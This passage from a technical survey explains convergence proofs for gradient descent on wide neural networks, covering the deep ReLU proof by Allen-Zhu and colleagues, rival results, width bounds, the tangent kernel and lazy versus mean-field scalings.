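The third term on the right comes from neurons that switch on or off. Its factor ω^(1/3) keeps it small enough not to matter when the weights stay close to their initial values.

### From the two properties to convergence

Let W′ be one step of gradient descent, −η∇Φ(W). The gradient term lowers the loss by η‖∇Φ‖², and the lower bound on the gradient turns this into a fixed proportion of the loss. The upper bound on the gradient, applied to each layer, controls the other two terms. Still leaving out constants and logarithms,

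Φ(W + W′) ≤ [1 − η s m/(d_out n²) + η n L² m ω^(1/3)/d_out + η² n² L² m²/d_out²] Φ(W).

The last term in the brackets is small compared with the gain if η is a small multiple of d_out s/(n^4 L² m). At that step size, each step reduces the loss by a fraction of order s²/(n^6 L²), which explains the number of steps in the theorem. The term with ω is small if ω^(1/3) is well below s/(n³L²).

As in the two-layer proof, the shrinking loss keeps the weights close to their start. The lengths of the steps form a geometric series, whose sum for each layer is of order

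n³ √d_out / (s √m).

A wide enough network therefore never leaves the region where the two properties hold. Substituting this distance for ω gives a sufficient width of order n^24 L^12 d_out/s^8, up to logarithmic factors. The exponents are so large because ω^(1/3) shrinks only as m^(−1/6), so each factor of n in the comparison becomes n^6 in the width.

Each weight matrix hardly moves, but the output can change by up to L√(m/d_out) times that movement, which is enough to fit any labels.

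### Why signals keep their size through many layers

To prove the two properties, Allen-Zhu and colleagues start with the random network before training. For a fixed vector h, the entries of W_ℓ h are Gaussian with variance 2‖h‖²/m, so the squared length of W_ℓ h is close to 2‖h‖². The ReLU sets about half of the entries to zero, which removes about half of the squared length. On average, each layer preserves the squared length of its input exactly, which is why the initial weights have variance 2/m.

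The deviations from this average partly cancel. With 1,000 neurons per layer, each layer multiplies the squared length by a random factor with a standard deviation of about 7%. If every layer increased the squared length by 7%, it would grow almost fourfold over twenty layers. Because the layers are random and independent, the standard deviation of its logarithm grows only with the square root of the depth. After twenty layers it is about 0.32, so the length typically changes by around 16%. The proof adds up the logarithms of the factors to show that the length deviates from 1 by more than a fraction r with probability at most of order nL e^(−c m r²/L), for some constant c.

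That argument covers one vector at a time. The proof also needs a bound for the worst possible vector, because training could cause a disturbance in any direction. A single layer, with its ReLUs fixed on or off, can stretch some vectors by a factor of about 2. Multiplying these worst cases over L layers gives 2^L, but a vector that one layer stretches strongly is usually not stretched strongly by the next.

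Allen-Zhu and colleagues use this by splitting the m coordinates into about L blocks. Within one block, they choose a grid of vectors fine enough to come close to every direction. For any one vector, the chance that the layers stretch it by a factor much larger than 1 is exponentially small in m/L. The grid has few enough points that the bound holds at all of them at once, and hence for every vector in the block. An arbitrary vector is a sum of about L such pieces, and adding their contributions gives a stretch of order √L instead of 2^L. A similar calculation bounds the backward signals, which carry the errors from the output to the earlier layers, by order √(m/d_out).

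Different inputs must also remain distinguishable, since no later layer can separate two inputs that an earlier layer has mapped to the same vector. If two inputs are a distance s apart, one layer multiplies their squared distance by at least about 1 − O(s). Over L layers, the squared distance therefore shrinks by at most a constant factor when s is at most a small multiple of 1/L. The theorem uses s as a lower bound on the distances between inputs and assumes that it is this small. This excludes no data, because inputs that are further apart also satisfy a smaller lower bound. But s must then be of order 1/L or less even for well-separated data, so the sufficient width grows at least as L^20, rather than as the L^12 that appears in its formula.

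### How many neurons can switch

As in the two-layer proof, the trained weights depend on the random initial weights. The proof therefore covers every change to the weights of norm at most ω, including one that an adversary chose after seeing the initial weights. The two-layer proof bounds how far each neuron's weights move, but the deep-network proof bounds only the movement of a whole layer. An adversary could concentrate that movement on the neurons that are easiest to switch on or off.

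The cost of this can be worked out for one layer. The inputs to its neurons, before the ReLU, are Gaussian numbers of typical size 1/√m. Suppose the vector of their changes has length ω. A neuron switches only if its change exceeds its starting value in size. For any threshold ξ, two groups of neurons can do this:

- About ξ m^(3/2) neurons start within ξ of zero, and the proof assumes that all of them switch.
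- Every other neuron needs a change larger than ξ. Since the squares of the changes add up to ω², at most ω²/ξ² neurons can have one.

The two numbers are equal when ξ = ω^(2/3)/√m, which gives about m ω^(2/3) switches. With L layers, the accumulated changes raise the count to order m ω^(2/3) L per layer. If ω is 0.001, ω^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large as ω.

The proof has to show together that few neurons switch and that the signals change little, because each fact depends on the other holding in earlier layers or at the same layer. Alternating between the two facts layer by layer would multiply the constants each time and make the bound exponential in depth again. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead write the change at layer ℓ as a sum of disturbances, each starting in one earlier layer and passing through the original random matrices. Together, those matrices stretch a vector by a factor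 of at most order √L, so the direct effects of the weight changes add up to at most order ω L^(3/2).

The switched neurons can add a larger change, up to order ω L^(5/2) ignoring a logarithmic factor. But a random matrix spreads a signal from a few neurons thinly over the whole next layer, so almost all of this change consists of shifts of order ω L^(5/2)/√m in each neuron's input, which are too small to switch many more neurons. The same constants therefore work at every depth, and the output vector of any layer changes by at most order ω L^(5/2), again ignoring a logarithmic factor. The backward signals are more sensitive. They can change by a fraction of order ω^(1/3) L², which comes from the square root of the share of neurons that switched, and this produces the factor ω^(1/3) in the semi-smoothness inequality.

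### Why the gradient cannot cancel

The gradient for a layer is a sum of n terms, one for each training example. Each term is the product of a backward signal and a forward signal, both of reasonable size, but the terms could cancel. The proof rules this out with Li and Liang's idea of using neurons that are close to one example's switching point.

The proof starts with the example that has the largest error and looks at the neurons of the last hidden layer. Because the inputs are separated, at least a fraction s/(40n) of these neurons have an input that is very close to zero on this example and more than twice as far from zero on every other example. The proof then splits off a small, independent random part of each neuron's weights, in the direction of the chosen example's signal. Among suitable values of this part, half leave the neuron on for the chosen example and half leave it off,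 while its state on every other example stays the same. The total gradient therefore cannot be small both when the neuron is on and when it is off.

Summing over these neurons gives a squared gradient of at least order (s m/(d_out n)) times the largest single loss. That loss is at least Φ/n, which is why the final bound contains n². As in Li and Liang's proof, a fine grid covers all possible error vectors. The bound at the starting weights extends to all weights within a distance of order s^(3/2)/(n^(9/2) L^6), up to logarithmic factors, because the gradient changes too little over that distance to cancel it.

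The guaranteed progress in this proof comes entirely from the last hidden layer, and the earlier layers only have to keep the inputs apart and the signals stable. According to Allen-Zhu and colleagues, similar bounds hold for the other layers but are much harder to prove, and leaving them out increases the training time by a factor polynomial in L. The theorem gives no reason to prefer a deeper network, since both the sufficient width and the number of steps increase with L.

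Proving semi-smoothness takes one more calculation, because it compares two sets of weights, both of which may differ from the starting weights. For any numbers a and b, ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) equals a − b multiplied by some factor between 0 and 1. The factor is 1 if the ReLU is on for both numbers and 0 if it is off for both. Applying this at every neuron turns the difference between two networks into a sum of products of matrices, and the stability bounds limit the size of these products. The change in any layer's output is at most order L^(3/2) times the change in the weights, so stacking many layers doesn't amplify small steps exponentially either.

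### Agreement with the tangent kernel at finite width

The same estimates show that a network of finite width stays close to its linearisation. For a fixed input x, with high probability, every change W′ of norm at most ω satisfies three bounds, again apart from logarithms:

- The gradient of the output changes by at most a fraction of order ω^(1/3) L³.
- With one output, f(x; W(0) + W′) differs from f(x; W(0)) + ∇f(x; W(0)) · W′ by at most order L³ ω^(4/3) √m.
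- For two fixed inputs x and x′, the tangent kernel changes by at most order ω^(1/3) L³ √(k(x, x) k(x′, x′)), where k is the kernel at the start.

Jacot and colleagues had proved that the kernel stays constant, but only in the limit of infinite width. The bounds here hold at finite width, and they apply to any new example fixed in advance as well as to the training set.

Gradient descent moves the weights by order 1/√m when n, L and s are fixed. Substituting this for ω shows that both the error of the linear approximation and the relative change of the kernel are at most of order m^(−1/6). Halving this bound requires a network 64 times as wide. The theorem proves that the kernel becomes constant as m grows, but its bound shrinks much more slowly than the change measured in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, which fell almost as fast as 1/m.

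### Other losses and architectures

The proof uses the loss only through its gradient with respect to the network's outputs. The statements about signals and switching neurons therefore also apply to other smooth losses, and only the last calculation differs. For a convex loss, the number of steps grows as 1/ε instead of log(1/ε). For a non-convex loss, stochastic gradient descent finds a point where the gradient is at most ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². With cross-entropy, gradient descent classifies every training example correctly after order n^6 L²/s² steps, up to logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on ε because a moderately small loss on each example is enough for the correct class to have the highest probability.

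Allen-Zhu and colleagues also sketch the changes needed for two other architectures. In a convolutional network, which processes images, each neuron is connected only to a small patch of the previous layer. They treat a simple version whose last hidden layer and output layer are fully connected, and the bounds become polynomial in the number of pixels as well. A residual network, or ResNet, adds each layer's input to its output. In their version,

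h_ℓ = ReLU(h_(ℓ−1) + τ W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1)),

with τ of order 1/(L log m). Each layer then differs so little from the identity that all of them together stretch a vector by a factor of at most 1.01. Several difficult lemmas become trivial, although the number of steps in the theorem remains of order n^6 L²/s² log(1/ε).

Most of these tools come from an earlier and harder proof. In *On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) studied networks that read a sequence one element at a time. At each position ℓ of a sequence of length L, their network computes h_ℓ = ReLU(W h_(ℓ−1) + A x_ℓ) and an output B h_ℓ. Running it over the whole sequence resembles passing a signal through L layers, except that all the layers share the matrix W. The simple layer-by-layer argument requires each layer's random weights to be independent of the signal entering that layer,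 as they are in a feedforward network. It fails for a recurrent network because the signal depends on W after W is first used.

The theorem nevertheless guarantees linear convergence when the first elements of any two training sequences are at least s apart and m is polynomial in n, L, 1/s, the output dimension and log(1/ε). Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that low training error can be useful in itself for recurrent networks, since many tasks these networks perform require memory. They believed this was the first convergence proof for training the hidden layers of any network with more than two layers and non-linear activations. The later proof for feedforward networks is 30 pages long, compared with 80 for this one.

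### Two other proofs from the same weeks

Two other groups independently proved convergence for deep networks in November 2018. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the prediction-based method of the two-layer proof. It covers networks with all layers trained on the squared loss and with smooth activation functions such as softplus, log(1 + e^z), which resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. When every layer is trained, the matrix that governs the errors is a sum of Gram matrices, one for each layer. None of these has negative eigenvalues, so it is enough to show that the eigenvalues of the last hidden layer's matrix stay positive. As in the ReLU proof, the guaranteed progress comes from that layer alone.

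For a plain network, the sufficient width contains a factor of 2^(O(L)), because in the analysis each layer can multiply an error in the Gram matrix by a constant. For a residual network whose added terms are scaled by 1/L, each layer multiplies the error by 1 + O(1/L). The product of these factors over L layers is bounded by a constant, so the sufficient width is polynomial in L. A similar result holds for convolutional residual networks.

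Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, studied binary classification. Their proof resembles that of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, but it requires a distance of at least s only between inputs with different labels. Under their losses, each example always pushes the output towards its label, so two nearly identical examples with the same label can't cancel. In regression, the errors on two nearly identical inputs can have opposite signs. The weaker assumption is much more realistic, because the smallest distance between any two randomly drawn examples usually shrinks as n grows, while the distance between two classes can stay the same.

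| | Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Du, Lee and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | Smooth | ReLU |
| Loss | Squared loss, with extensions to other smooth losses | Squared loss | A family of classification losses |
| Condition on the data | All inputs at least s apart | Smallest eigenvalue of a deep Gram matrix is positive | Inputs with different labels at least s apart |
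| Width as depth grows, plain network | Polynomial | Exponential | Polynomial |
| Algorithm | Full and stochastic gradient descent | Full gradient descent | Full and stochastic gradient descent |

In the theorem of Zou and colleagues, the required width does not depend on the target loss ε for some loss functions, but it can grow as 1/ε for those whose slope shrinks in proportion to their value. A width polynomial in n, L and 1/s is enough to classify every training example correctly in all the cases the theorem covers, because correct classification does not require an arbitrarily small loss.

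The two groups that studied regression disagreed about how to compare their results. Du, Lee and colleagues presented the exponential gap between their width bounds for plain and residual networks as an advantage of residual connections. Allen-Zhu and colleagues replied that this gap doesn't exist for ReLU networks, since their own bounds are polynomial for both types. Allen-Zhu and colleagues are right about this. Du, Lee and colleagues themselves note that the exponential arises in their analysis and that ReLUs with careful initialisation may avoid it. Their bound also shows only that an exponential width is sufficient for plain networks, so it can't establish that plain networks need that width.

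Du, Lee and colleagues have the better argument on the number of examples, n. The width they require grows as n^4, and they observed that practical datasets are very large while plain networks are rarely very deep. ImageNet has about a million images, and VGG, a standard image classifier, has about 16 layers. They also objected that the width in the ReLU theorem depended on the target error. Allen-Zhu and colleagues removed that dependence in a later version by changing half a line of the proof.

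The required width contains the inverse fourth power of the smallest eigenvalue as well as n^4. Allen-Zhu and colleagues objected that Du, Lee and colleagues had proved this eigenvalue to be positive without showing how small it can be, or how it depends on n and L. The ReLU theorem also has a hidden dependence on depth, because its formulas require s to be at most of order 1/L, but that dependence is known and polynomial. Du, Lee and colleagues concluded that the two papers differ too much in setting and data assumptions to be compared fairly, and called them complementary.

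### Loss landscapes in practical networks

Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are large and may not apply directly to practical networks. They did not try to reduce the exponents because their aim was to obtain the first polynomial bound. To check whether practical training has the two properties, they trained VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a standard learning-rate schedule. They plotted the loss surface around the current weights after 5, 40, 90, 120, 130 and 160 passes through the data. The two horizontal axes of each plot are the gradient direction and the direction in which the loss curves downwards most strongly, along which an escape route from a saddle point would appear.

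In these plots, moving against the gradient lowers the loss enough that training does not need to search for directions of negative curvature. Allen-Zhu and colleagues made similar plots for residual networks with 32 and 110 layers, for the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, and for CIFAR-10 with noisy labels.

In practical training, the weights often move further than the distance ω that the theorems allow. Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that the gradient remains large and useful beyond ω, where the proof no longer explains why. The plots suggest that the loss behaves well over a larger region than the proof covers, but they show only two directions among millions and don't test the constants in the inequalities. They also give no evidence that the tangent kernel stays fixed.

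## How wide the network must be and how it must be started

With constants dropped, Du and colleagues' width of n^6/λ0^4 rises from 5,184 in the two-point example to 10^26 for 1,000 inputs with λ0 = 0.01. Practical training needs far less width. In *Towards moderate overparameterization*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) trained two-layer networks on 100 or 200 random points of the unit sphere with random Gaussian labels. They varied the width m and the input dimension d, ran each setting ten times, and counted a run as a success if the relative error fell below 0.25% within 15,000 steps. Runs began to succeed almost exactly where the number of trained weights, md, passed n. For 100 inputs in 20 dimensions, that is about five neurons.

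Later proofs closed much of this gap. Some only sharpened the estimates, while others changed the activation function, the data, the starting weights or the set of trained layers.

### Sharper estimates with a frozen output layer

Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, kept the structure of Du and colleagues' proof but replaced its probability bounds. They used the Frobenius norm and bounded the change in each entry of the kernel matrix with Bernstein's inequality, which uses the independence of the neurons. The earlier proof had applied Markov's inequality to the sum of all the changes. Without any new assumption, the sufficient width falls to n^4/λ0^4, and the failure probability δ enters only through a logarithm. For 1,000 inputs with λ0 = 0.01, this is 10^20 instead of 10^26.

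Song and Yang went further by bounding the norm of the matrix directly, treating it as an average of m independent random matrices, one per neuron. The gain depends on two properties of the data: α, which limits how far a single neuron's matrix can be from the average, and θ, which limits the inner product of any two inputs to at most θ/√n in absolute value. The sufficient width is n² α(α + θ²)/λ0^4, which is quadratic in n only if α and θ stay bounded. For random inputs on the sphere with n larger than d, both α and θ² grow roughly like n/d, so the width grows like n^4/d². A quadratic bound therefore needs nearly orthogonal inputs, with d at least of order n. They left open whether a width proportional to n, or even md proportional to n, is enough for ReLU networks.

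Oymak and Soltanolkotabi dropped another wasteful assumption, that all n examples pull a neuron in the same direction. The strength of the combined pull depends on the norm ‖X‖ of the matrix X whose rows are the inputs. This norm equals √n only when all the inputs are parallel, and it is about √(n/d) for random inputs with n ≥ d. They also bounded the movement of all the weights together, which is of order √n, while the starting weights together have length about √(md).

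With a smooth activation such as softplus, a network with md of order n² fits random inputs on the sphere, provided n lies between d and a multiple of d². The ReLU's kink adds a factor of (n/d)², so the sufficient width is of order n^4/d³. Both kinds of network reach relative error ε in about (n/d) log(1/ε) steps. For ReLU networks on arbitrary inputs with separation s, the width bound is much larger, n^9 ‖X‖^6/s^4, which is between n^9/s^4 and n^12/s^4 depending on the data.

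*An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) reduced the width required for deep networks in Allen-Zhu and colleagues' setting from n^24 L^12/s^8 to n^8 L^12/s^4. Zou and Gu proved a larger lower bound on the gradient and a smaller upper bound on the length of the weights' path. The number of training steps fell from n^6 L²/s² to n² L²/s, up to a logarithmic factor. For stochastic gradient descent on batches of b examples, the width they require is still n^17 L^12/(b^4 s^8). Noy, Xu and colleagues calculated in *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that even the better of these bounds would require about 10^172 weights for a network of 1,001 layers trained on ImageNet.

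### Training the output layer as well

For smooth activations, *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) proved that one layer of width n is enough and the other layers can have constant width. The method doesn't work for the ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs and jumps at zero.

Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, avoided both difficulties by training every layer, including the output layer. As in Du, Lee and colleagues' proof, a lower bound on the eigenvalues of one layer's Gram matrix is then enough. Nguyen uses the output layer, whose Gram matrix depends only on the last hidden layer's activations. A ReLU's slope can jump, but its output never changes faster than its input, so the proof only has to track those activations and doesn't need to count neurons that switch on or off.

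The required width depends on the start:

- If the output weights start at zero and the hidden weights are large enough, a last hidden layer of width n suffices.
- With LeCun initialisation, in which the variance of each weight is one over the number of inputs to its neuron, a two-layer network needs a width of order n². The inputs must be random, with a dimension that grows with n.
- A deeper network needs a last hidden layer of order n³ times the cube of the input dimension or of the other layers' width, whichever is larger. Its output weights must also start smaller than in LeCun's scheme.

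The deep bound is therefore close to cubic in n only if the input dimension and the other layers are very small. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, the extra factor is about 3 × 10^10.

Polaczyk and Cyranka (2022), in *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks*, lowered the two-layer bound to about n^1.25, also for random inputs, LeCun initialisation and training of both layers. They first studied infinitesimal steps, using a generalised gradient defined at the kink. Their convergence condition requires n^2.5/m² to be small, which gives the exponent 1.25. They then showed that stochastic gradient descent closely follows the same path if its steps are small enough, but the theorem gives no formula for how small.

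Much of the gain in these two results comes from making the problem easier. Allen-Zhu and colleagues froze the output layer because training all the layers together can amount to training only the last one, and a short calculation suggests that this happens here. With LeCun initialisation and inputs of length √d, the output weights contribute about m/2 to each diagonal entry of the tangent kernel, while the hidden weights contribute about d/2. If m is n² and d is at most n, the output layer's contribution is at least n times as large. Training is then close to fitting the output weights on fixed random features, which is a convex problem. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed that this problem already has a solution with zero training error when the width is of order n log² n, divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the activations' expected Gram matrix.

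Polaczyk and Cyranka also adapted their method to the case where only the hidden layer is trained. The required width then rises to n⁵/d⁴, which is n³ when d is √n. This is larger than Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's n⁴/d³ by a factor of n/d, so the new technique alone does not explain the small exponent.

Noy and colleagues avoided the problem of the ReLU's kink by changing the network during training. A second, untrained random network determines which neurons are on for each example. Because these activation patterns never change, a width of order n² L is enough for networks whose depth L is at least of order log n. After training, the modified network can be converted into an ordinary ReLU network of the same size with identical outputs on the training inputs, but the two may differ on new inputs. The theorem therefore covers gradient descent on the modified network, not on an ordinary ReLU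 network.

Noy and colleagues' bound can't be tight in general, although they suggested it might be after networks narrower than n² L failed to reach zero loss in their experiment on synthetic data. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's experiments, two-layer networks succeeded once md passed n, and the network of 512 neurons in Zhang and colleagues' experiment fitted 99.34% of 50,000 random labels.

The table compares the bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The third column gives the width for 1,000 random inputs in 100 dimensions, using s = 1 and λ0 = 0.1 (roughly its value for such inputs) and ignoring factors of L.

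| Result | Sufficient width | Example | Source of the gain | Price or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, two layers | n^6/λ0^4 | 10^22 | Starting point for two layers | Frozen output layer |
| Song and Yang | n^4/λ0^4 | 10^16 | Sharper probability bounds | None beyond the original proof |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, smooth | n²/d | 10^4 | Norm of the data matrix, movement of all weights together | Smooth activation, random inputs |
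| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, ReLU | n^4/d³ | 10^6 | The same | Random inputs |
| Nguyen, two layers | n² | 10^6 | Trained output layer | Random inputs |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka | n^1.25 | 5,600 | Trained output layer, analysis of infinitesimal steps | Random inputs, unspecified small step size |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | n^24 L^12/s^8 | 10^72 | Starting point for deep networks | All inputs separated |
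| Zou and colleagues | n^26 L^38 | 10^78 | Separation needed only between classes | Binary classification |
| Zou and Gu | n^8 L^12/s^4 | 10^24 | Larger gradient bound, shorter path | All inputs separated |
| Noy and colleagues | n² L | 10^6 | Fixed activation patterns | Trains a surrogate network |
| Nguyen, deep | n³ × (larger of d and other widths)³ | 10^15 | Trained output layer | Random inputs, constant depth, small output weights |
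| Nguyen, special start | n | 1,000 | Zero output weights, large hidden weights | Start chosen to suit the data |

All these widths are for fitting the training data, and proofs of stronger conclusions need wider networks. Song and Yang needed a width of order n^6 instead of n^4 to predict the training error at every step from the labels, and n^14 to obtain Arora and colleagues' guarantee on new data. For classification, other proofs state the width in terms of the NTK margin γ and can require far fewer neurons.

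### How small λ0 can be

A bound such as n^4/λ0^4 is only as good as the available lower bound on λ0. For high-dimensional data, the formula for H∞ provides one. Writing ρ for x_i · x_j, its power series is

H∞_ij = ρ/4 + ρ²/(2π) + ρ^4/(12π) + …,

with no negative coefficients. For each power k, the matrix with entries ρ^k is itself a Gram matrix and has no negative eigenvalues. It follows that λ0 is at least 1/(2π) times the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of squared inner products, one of the quantities in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's bounds. For random inputs on the sphere it stays above a constant as long as n is at most a small multiple of d². With more than d(d+1)/2 inputs this matrix always has a zero eigenvalue, and the lower bound has to come from higher powers, whose coefficients are smaller.

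For arbitrary separated inputs of length 1 with a constant last coordinate, Zou and Gu give λ0 ≥ C s/n². Substituting this into Du and colleagues' theorem turns n^6/λ0^4 into n^14/s^4. The later bound for data on the sphere doesn't depend on n. It is of order s², apart from a factor that depends on the dimension and on log(1/s), and it is better than Zou and Gu's bound unless two inputs are so close that s is below about 1/n².

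In a fixed dimension, no positive lower bound on λ0 can hold for all n, because the inputs get closer together as n grows. Among 1,000 random points on the unit sphere in three dimensions, the closest pair is typically about 0.003 apart, which forces λ0 below about 0.00045. Here this distance shrinks like 1/n, so n^6/λ0^4 grows at least as fast as n^10, and for 1,000 points it exceeds 10^31. For random inputs in d dimensions, the closest pair raises the exponent of n from 6 to at least 6 + 8/(d − 1), so the effect weakens quickly as d increases.

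The smallest eigenvalue also limits the speed of training. Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, averaged the loss over the examples, so the matrix in their analysis is H∞/n. They proved that for random inputs the eigenvalues of this matrix approach a fixed sequence that decreases to zero, so the largest eigenvalue of H∞ grows in proportion to n. But λ0 can't exceed 1/2. Even with the largest stable step, the slowest part of the error therefore shrinks by a fraction of at most order 1/n per step.

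That slow rate matters only if the labels have a substantial component along the slow directions. Su and Yang assumed that the labels come from a function built from finitely many of the kernel's eigenfunctions, such as a polynomial when the inputs are uniform on the sphere. The training error then falls at a rate that doesn't depend on n, and a width of order n log n is enough to bring it down to order 1/√n. The guarantee doesn't cover reducing the error below that level, and it doesn't apply to random labels.

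### Explicit widths from a computer-checked proof

The bounds in the table leave out constants, which can be large. Zhu's theorem for two-layer networks states every constant, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it. The theorem assumes the following:

- The activation function and its slope are bounded, and the slope changes at a limited rate. Lean has verified this for tanh.
- The smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel is at least some λ0 > 0.
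- Neurons start in pairs that cancel each other's output, and their biases (constant terms added to their inputs) stay fixed.
- Training minimises the squared loss with infinitesimal steps.
- The width satisfies two explicit conditions, one for the kernel at the start and one for its drift during training.

From these assumptions, Zhu derived the rest of the argument: the path of gradient descent exists and is unique, no neuron moves far, the kernel stays close to its starting value, and the squared error at time t is at most ‖y‖² e^(−λ0 t/2). The version first submitted for review assumed the bound on each neuron's movement, but the final version proves it.

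For tanh and 16 random inputs in eight dimensions, Zhu numerically estimated λ0 to be between 0.048 and 0.066. The condition for the start then requires about 1.8 × 10^8 to 2.7 × 10^8 neurons, and the condition for the drift requires 2.5 × 10^15 to 5.4 × 10^15. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, the drift condition requires 1.0 × 10^16 to 5.5 × 10^16.

Writing the proof in Lean also exposed a loose step at the start of training. The matrix version of Bernstein's inequality needs a bound on the variance of the random kernel matrix, and the usual bound assumes that every neuron pair's contribution is as large as it could be. Zhu estimated the variance itself and calculated how many neurons are needed to keep the kernel within 0.3 of its average with 99% probability. For 16 inputs, the number falls by a factor of 36 to 53, from about 400,000 to between 7,500 and 11,200. For 32 inputs, it falls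 by a factor of 94 to 121.

Lean has checked the sharper inequality, but the savings are numerical estimates. The main theorem still uses the cruder variance bound. Replacing it with the sharper bound would not change the total width, because the drift condition already requires more than ten million times as many neurons as the condition at initialisation.

### What the proofs assume about the start

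With the factor 1/√m, the random starting output is of order κ, and it adds a random term to the trained network's predictions on new inputs. A smaller κ shrinks this term without changing H(0). But smaller starting weights also put each neuron closer to its switching point, and in Arora and colleagues' version of the convergence theorem for general κ, the required width grows as 1/κ², so reducing κ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the required width by 10,000.

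Pairing the neurons avoids this trade-off. Each neuron gets a twin with the same starting weights w_r and the opposite output weight, so the starting output is exactly zero. The tangent kernel doesn't cancel, because it contains a_r², which is 1 for both twins, but only half of the neurons are independent. Zhu starts the network this way, as do Su and Yang. Su and Yang expected that their analysis would need a width of order n² with a more common start, but suspected this might be an artefact of the method.

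The theorems also allow different step sizes. Du and colleagues require one of order λ0/n², whereas Oymak and Soltanolkotabi allow one of order 1/‖X‖². The largest eigenvalue of H∞ lies between ‖X‖²/4 and ‖X‖²/2, so Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's step size is within a constant factor of the largest stable step for a fixed kernel.

The requirement that inputs have length 1 is mostly a convenience, and Zou and Gu note that lengths between two positive constants would also work. But it hides the fact that a ReLU network without biases can't fit arbitrary labels on two inputs that point in the same direction, because doubling an input doubles the output. Adding a constant coordinate to every input, as Allen-Zhu and colleagues do, removes this problem.

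### Scale decides whether the kernel stays fixed

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, who named lazy training, showed that it doesn't depend on width as such. A model becomes lazy when its output is multiplied by a large enough factor, provided that the starting output stays small. A model with one weight is enough to see why. Let

f(w) = α (w² − 1),

start at w = 1, where the output is 0, and train it to output 1. Training ends at w² = 1 + 1/α. The tangent kernel is the squared slope, 4α²w², so it grows by the factor 1 + 1/α. With α = 1 the kernel doubles, but with α = 100 it changes by only 1%.

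Subtracting 1 matters as much as the factor α. Without it, the model f(w) = αw² starts with an output of α. To bring the output to 1, training has to reduce w² to 1/α, which shrinks the kernel by the same factor, a 99% loss when α = 100. A theorem that relies on a large scale therefore also needs a small or cancelled starting output.

The same reasoning applies to any smooth model α h(w) with h = 0 at the start. To change the output by 1, the weights have to move a distance of about 1/(α‖∇h‖). Over that distance, the gradient changes by a fraction of about

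‖∇²h‖ / (α ‖∇h‖²),

where ∇²h is the matrix of second derivatives. A larger α makes this fraction smaller at any width, though the step size must shrink like 1/α² to keep training stable.

For a two-layer network with a smooth activation and fixed output weights, we can take h to be the average of the neurons' contributions, (1/m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r · x). The squared length of its gradient and the norm of its second derivative are both of order 1/m, so the fraction is of order 1/α. The factor 1/√m in the theorems corresponds to α = √m. In this formula, width leads to lazy training only because the usual scaling makes α grow with the width.

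This calculation depends on measuring movement by the Euclidean length of the change in all the weights together. Zhu calculated that if one instead measures only how far the weights of the furthest-moving neuron move, the norm of the second derivative grows like √m for a network with the factor 1/√m. The same argument then gives no useful bound on the error of the linear approximation.

Nguyen's result with width n uses scale in the same way. In a two-layer network with zero output weights, multiplying the hidden weights by β multiplies one side of the main convergence condition by β² and the other by at most about β. A large enough β therefore satisfies the condition without extra neurons.

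### Scalings in which the neurons keep moving

With α = 1, the mean-field scaling, each neuron's contribution is multiplied by 1/m. If all m neurons move by a distance r, the output changes by at most about (1/m) × m × r = r. Fitting labels of ordinary size therefore requires typical movements of order 1, however wide the network is, so the activation patterns and the tangent kernel also change. The step size has to grow in proportion to m because each neuron's gradient also has the factor 1/m.

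Mean-field theory takes the limit of infinite width, describes the network by the distribution of its neurons' weights, and studies how that distribution changes during training. Under certain conditions, including a single hidden layer, the distribution converges to one with the lowest possible loss. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi point out that this work covers the limit, not networks of a given finite width. The proofs in the table don't transfer to the mean-field scaling, because they rely on an eigenvalue of a kernel that barely changes during training.

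Yang and Hu later extended the idea to deeper networks with their maximal-update scaling, which sets the starting weights and learning rates layer by layer so that the activations in every hidden layer change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width. For one hidden layer, it coincides with the mean-field scaling. They compared the two regimes by training word2vec, a model that represents words as vectors, on the text8 dataset. With the kernel scaling at infinite width, the vectors stayed random and scored close to zero on word analogies, while those trained with the maximal-update scaling scored well above zero.

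St-Arnaud and colleagues dispute that a network in the kernel regime has static features. They argue that Yang and Hu's result depends on using a single hidden layer with an identity activation and coding each word as a separate coordinate. In that setup, different words start with independent random vectors, so the static features contain no information about how similar the words are. With two or more hidden layers and ReLUs, the features of different words are correlated from the start.

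St-Arnaud and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on text8. When they increased the width from 10,000 to 30,000, the Euclidean length of the change in the last hidden layer rose from 4.9 to 10.6, and the largest change in any one neuron rose from 0.096 to 0.138. The total change therefore grew faster than the largest single change, but the results at these two widths do not show the changes in single neurons vanishing. St-Arnaud and colleagues also proved that the inner product of two inputs' hidden activations changes during training with probability 1, even at infinite width.

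The two positions are compatible. The combined change of the m neurons has a length of order 1, but the layer's activation vector has a length of order √m, so the change relative to that vector still vanishes as m grows. The proposition by St-Arnaud and colleagues shows that the inner product is not constant, but it doesn't bound the size of the change relative to the inner product.

### Depth relative to width

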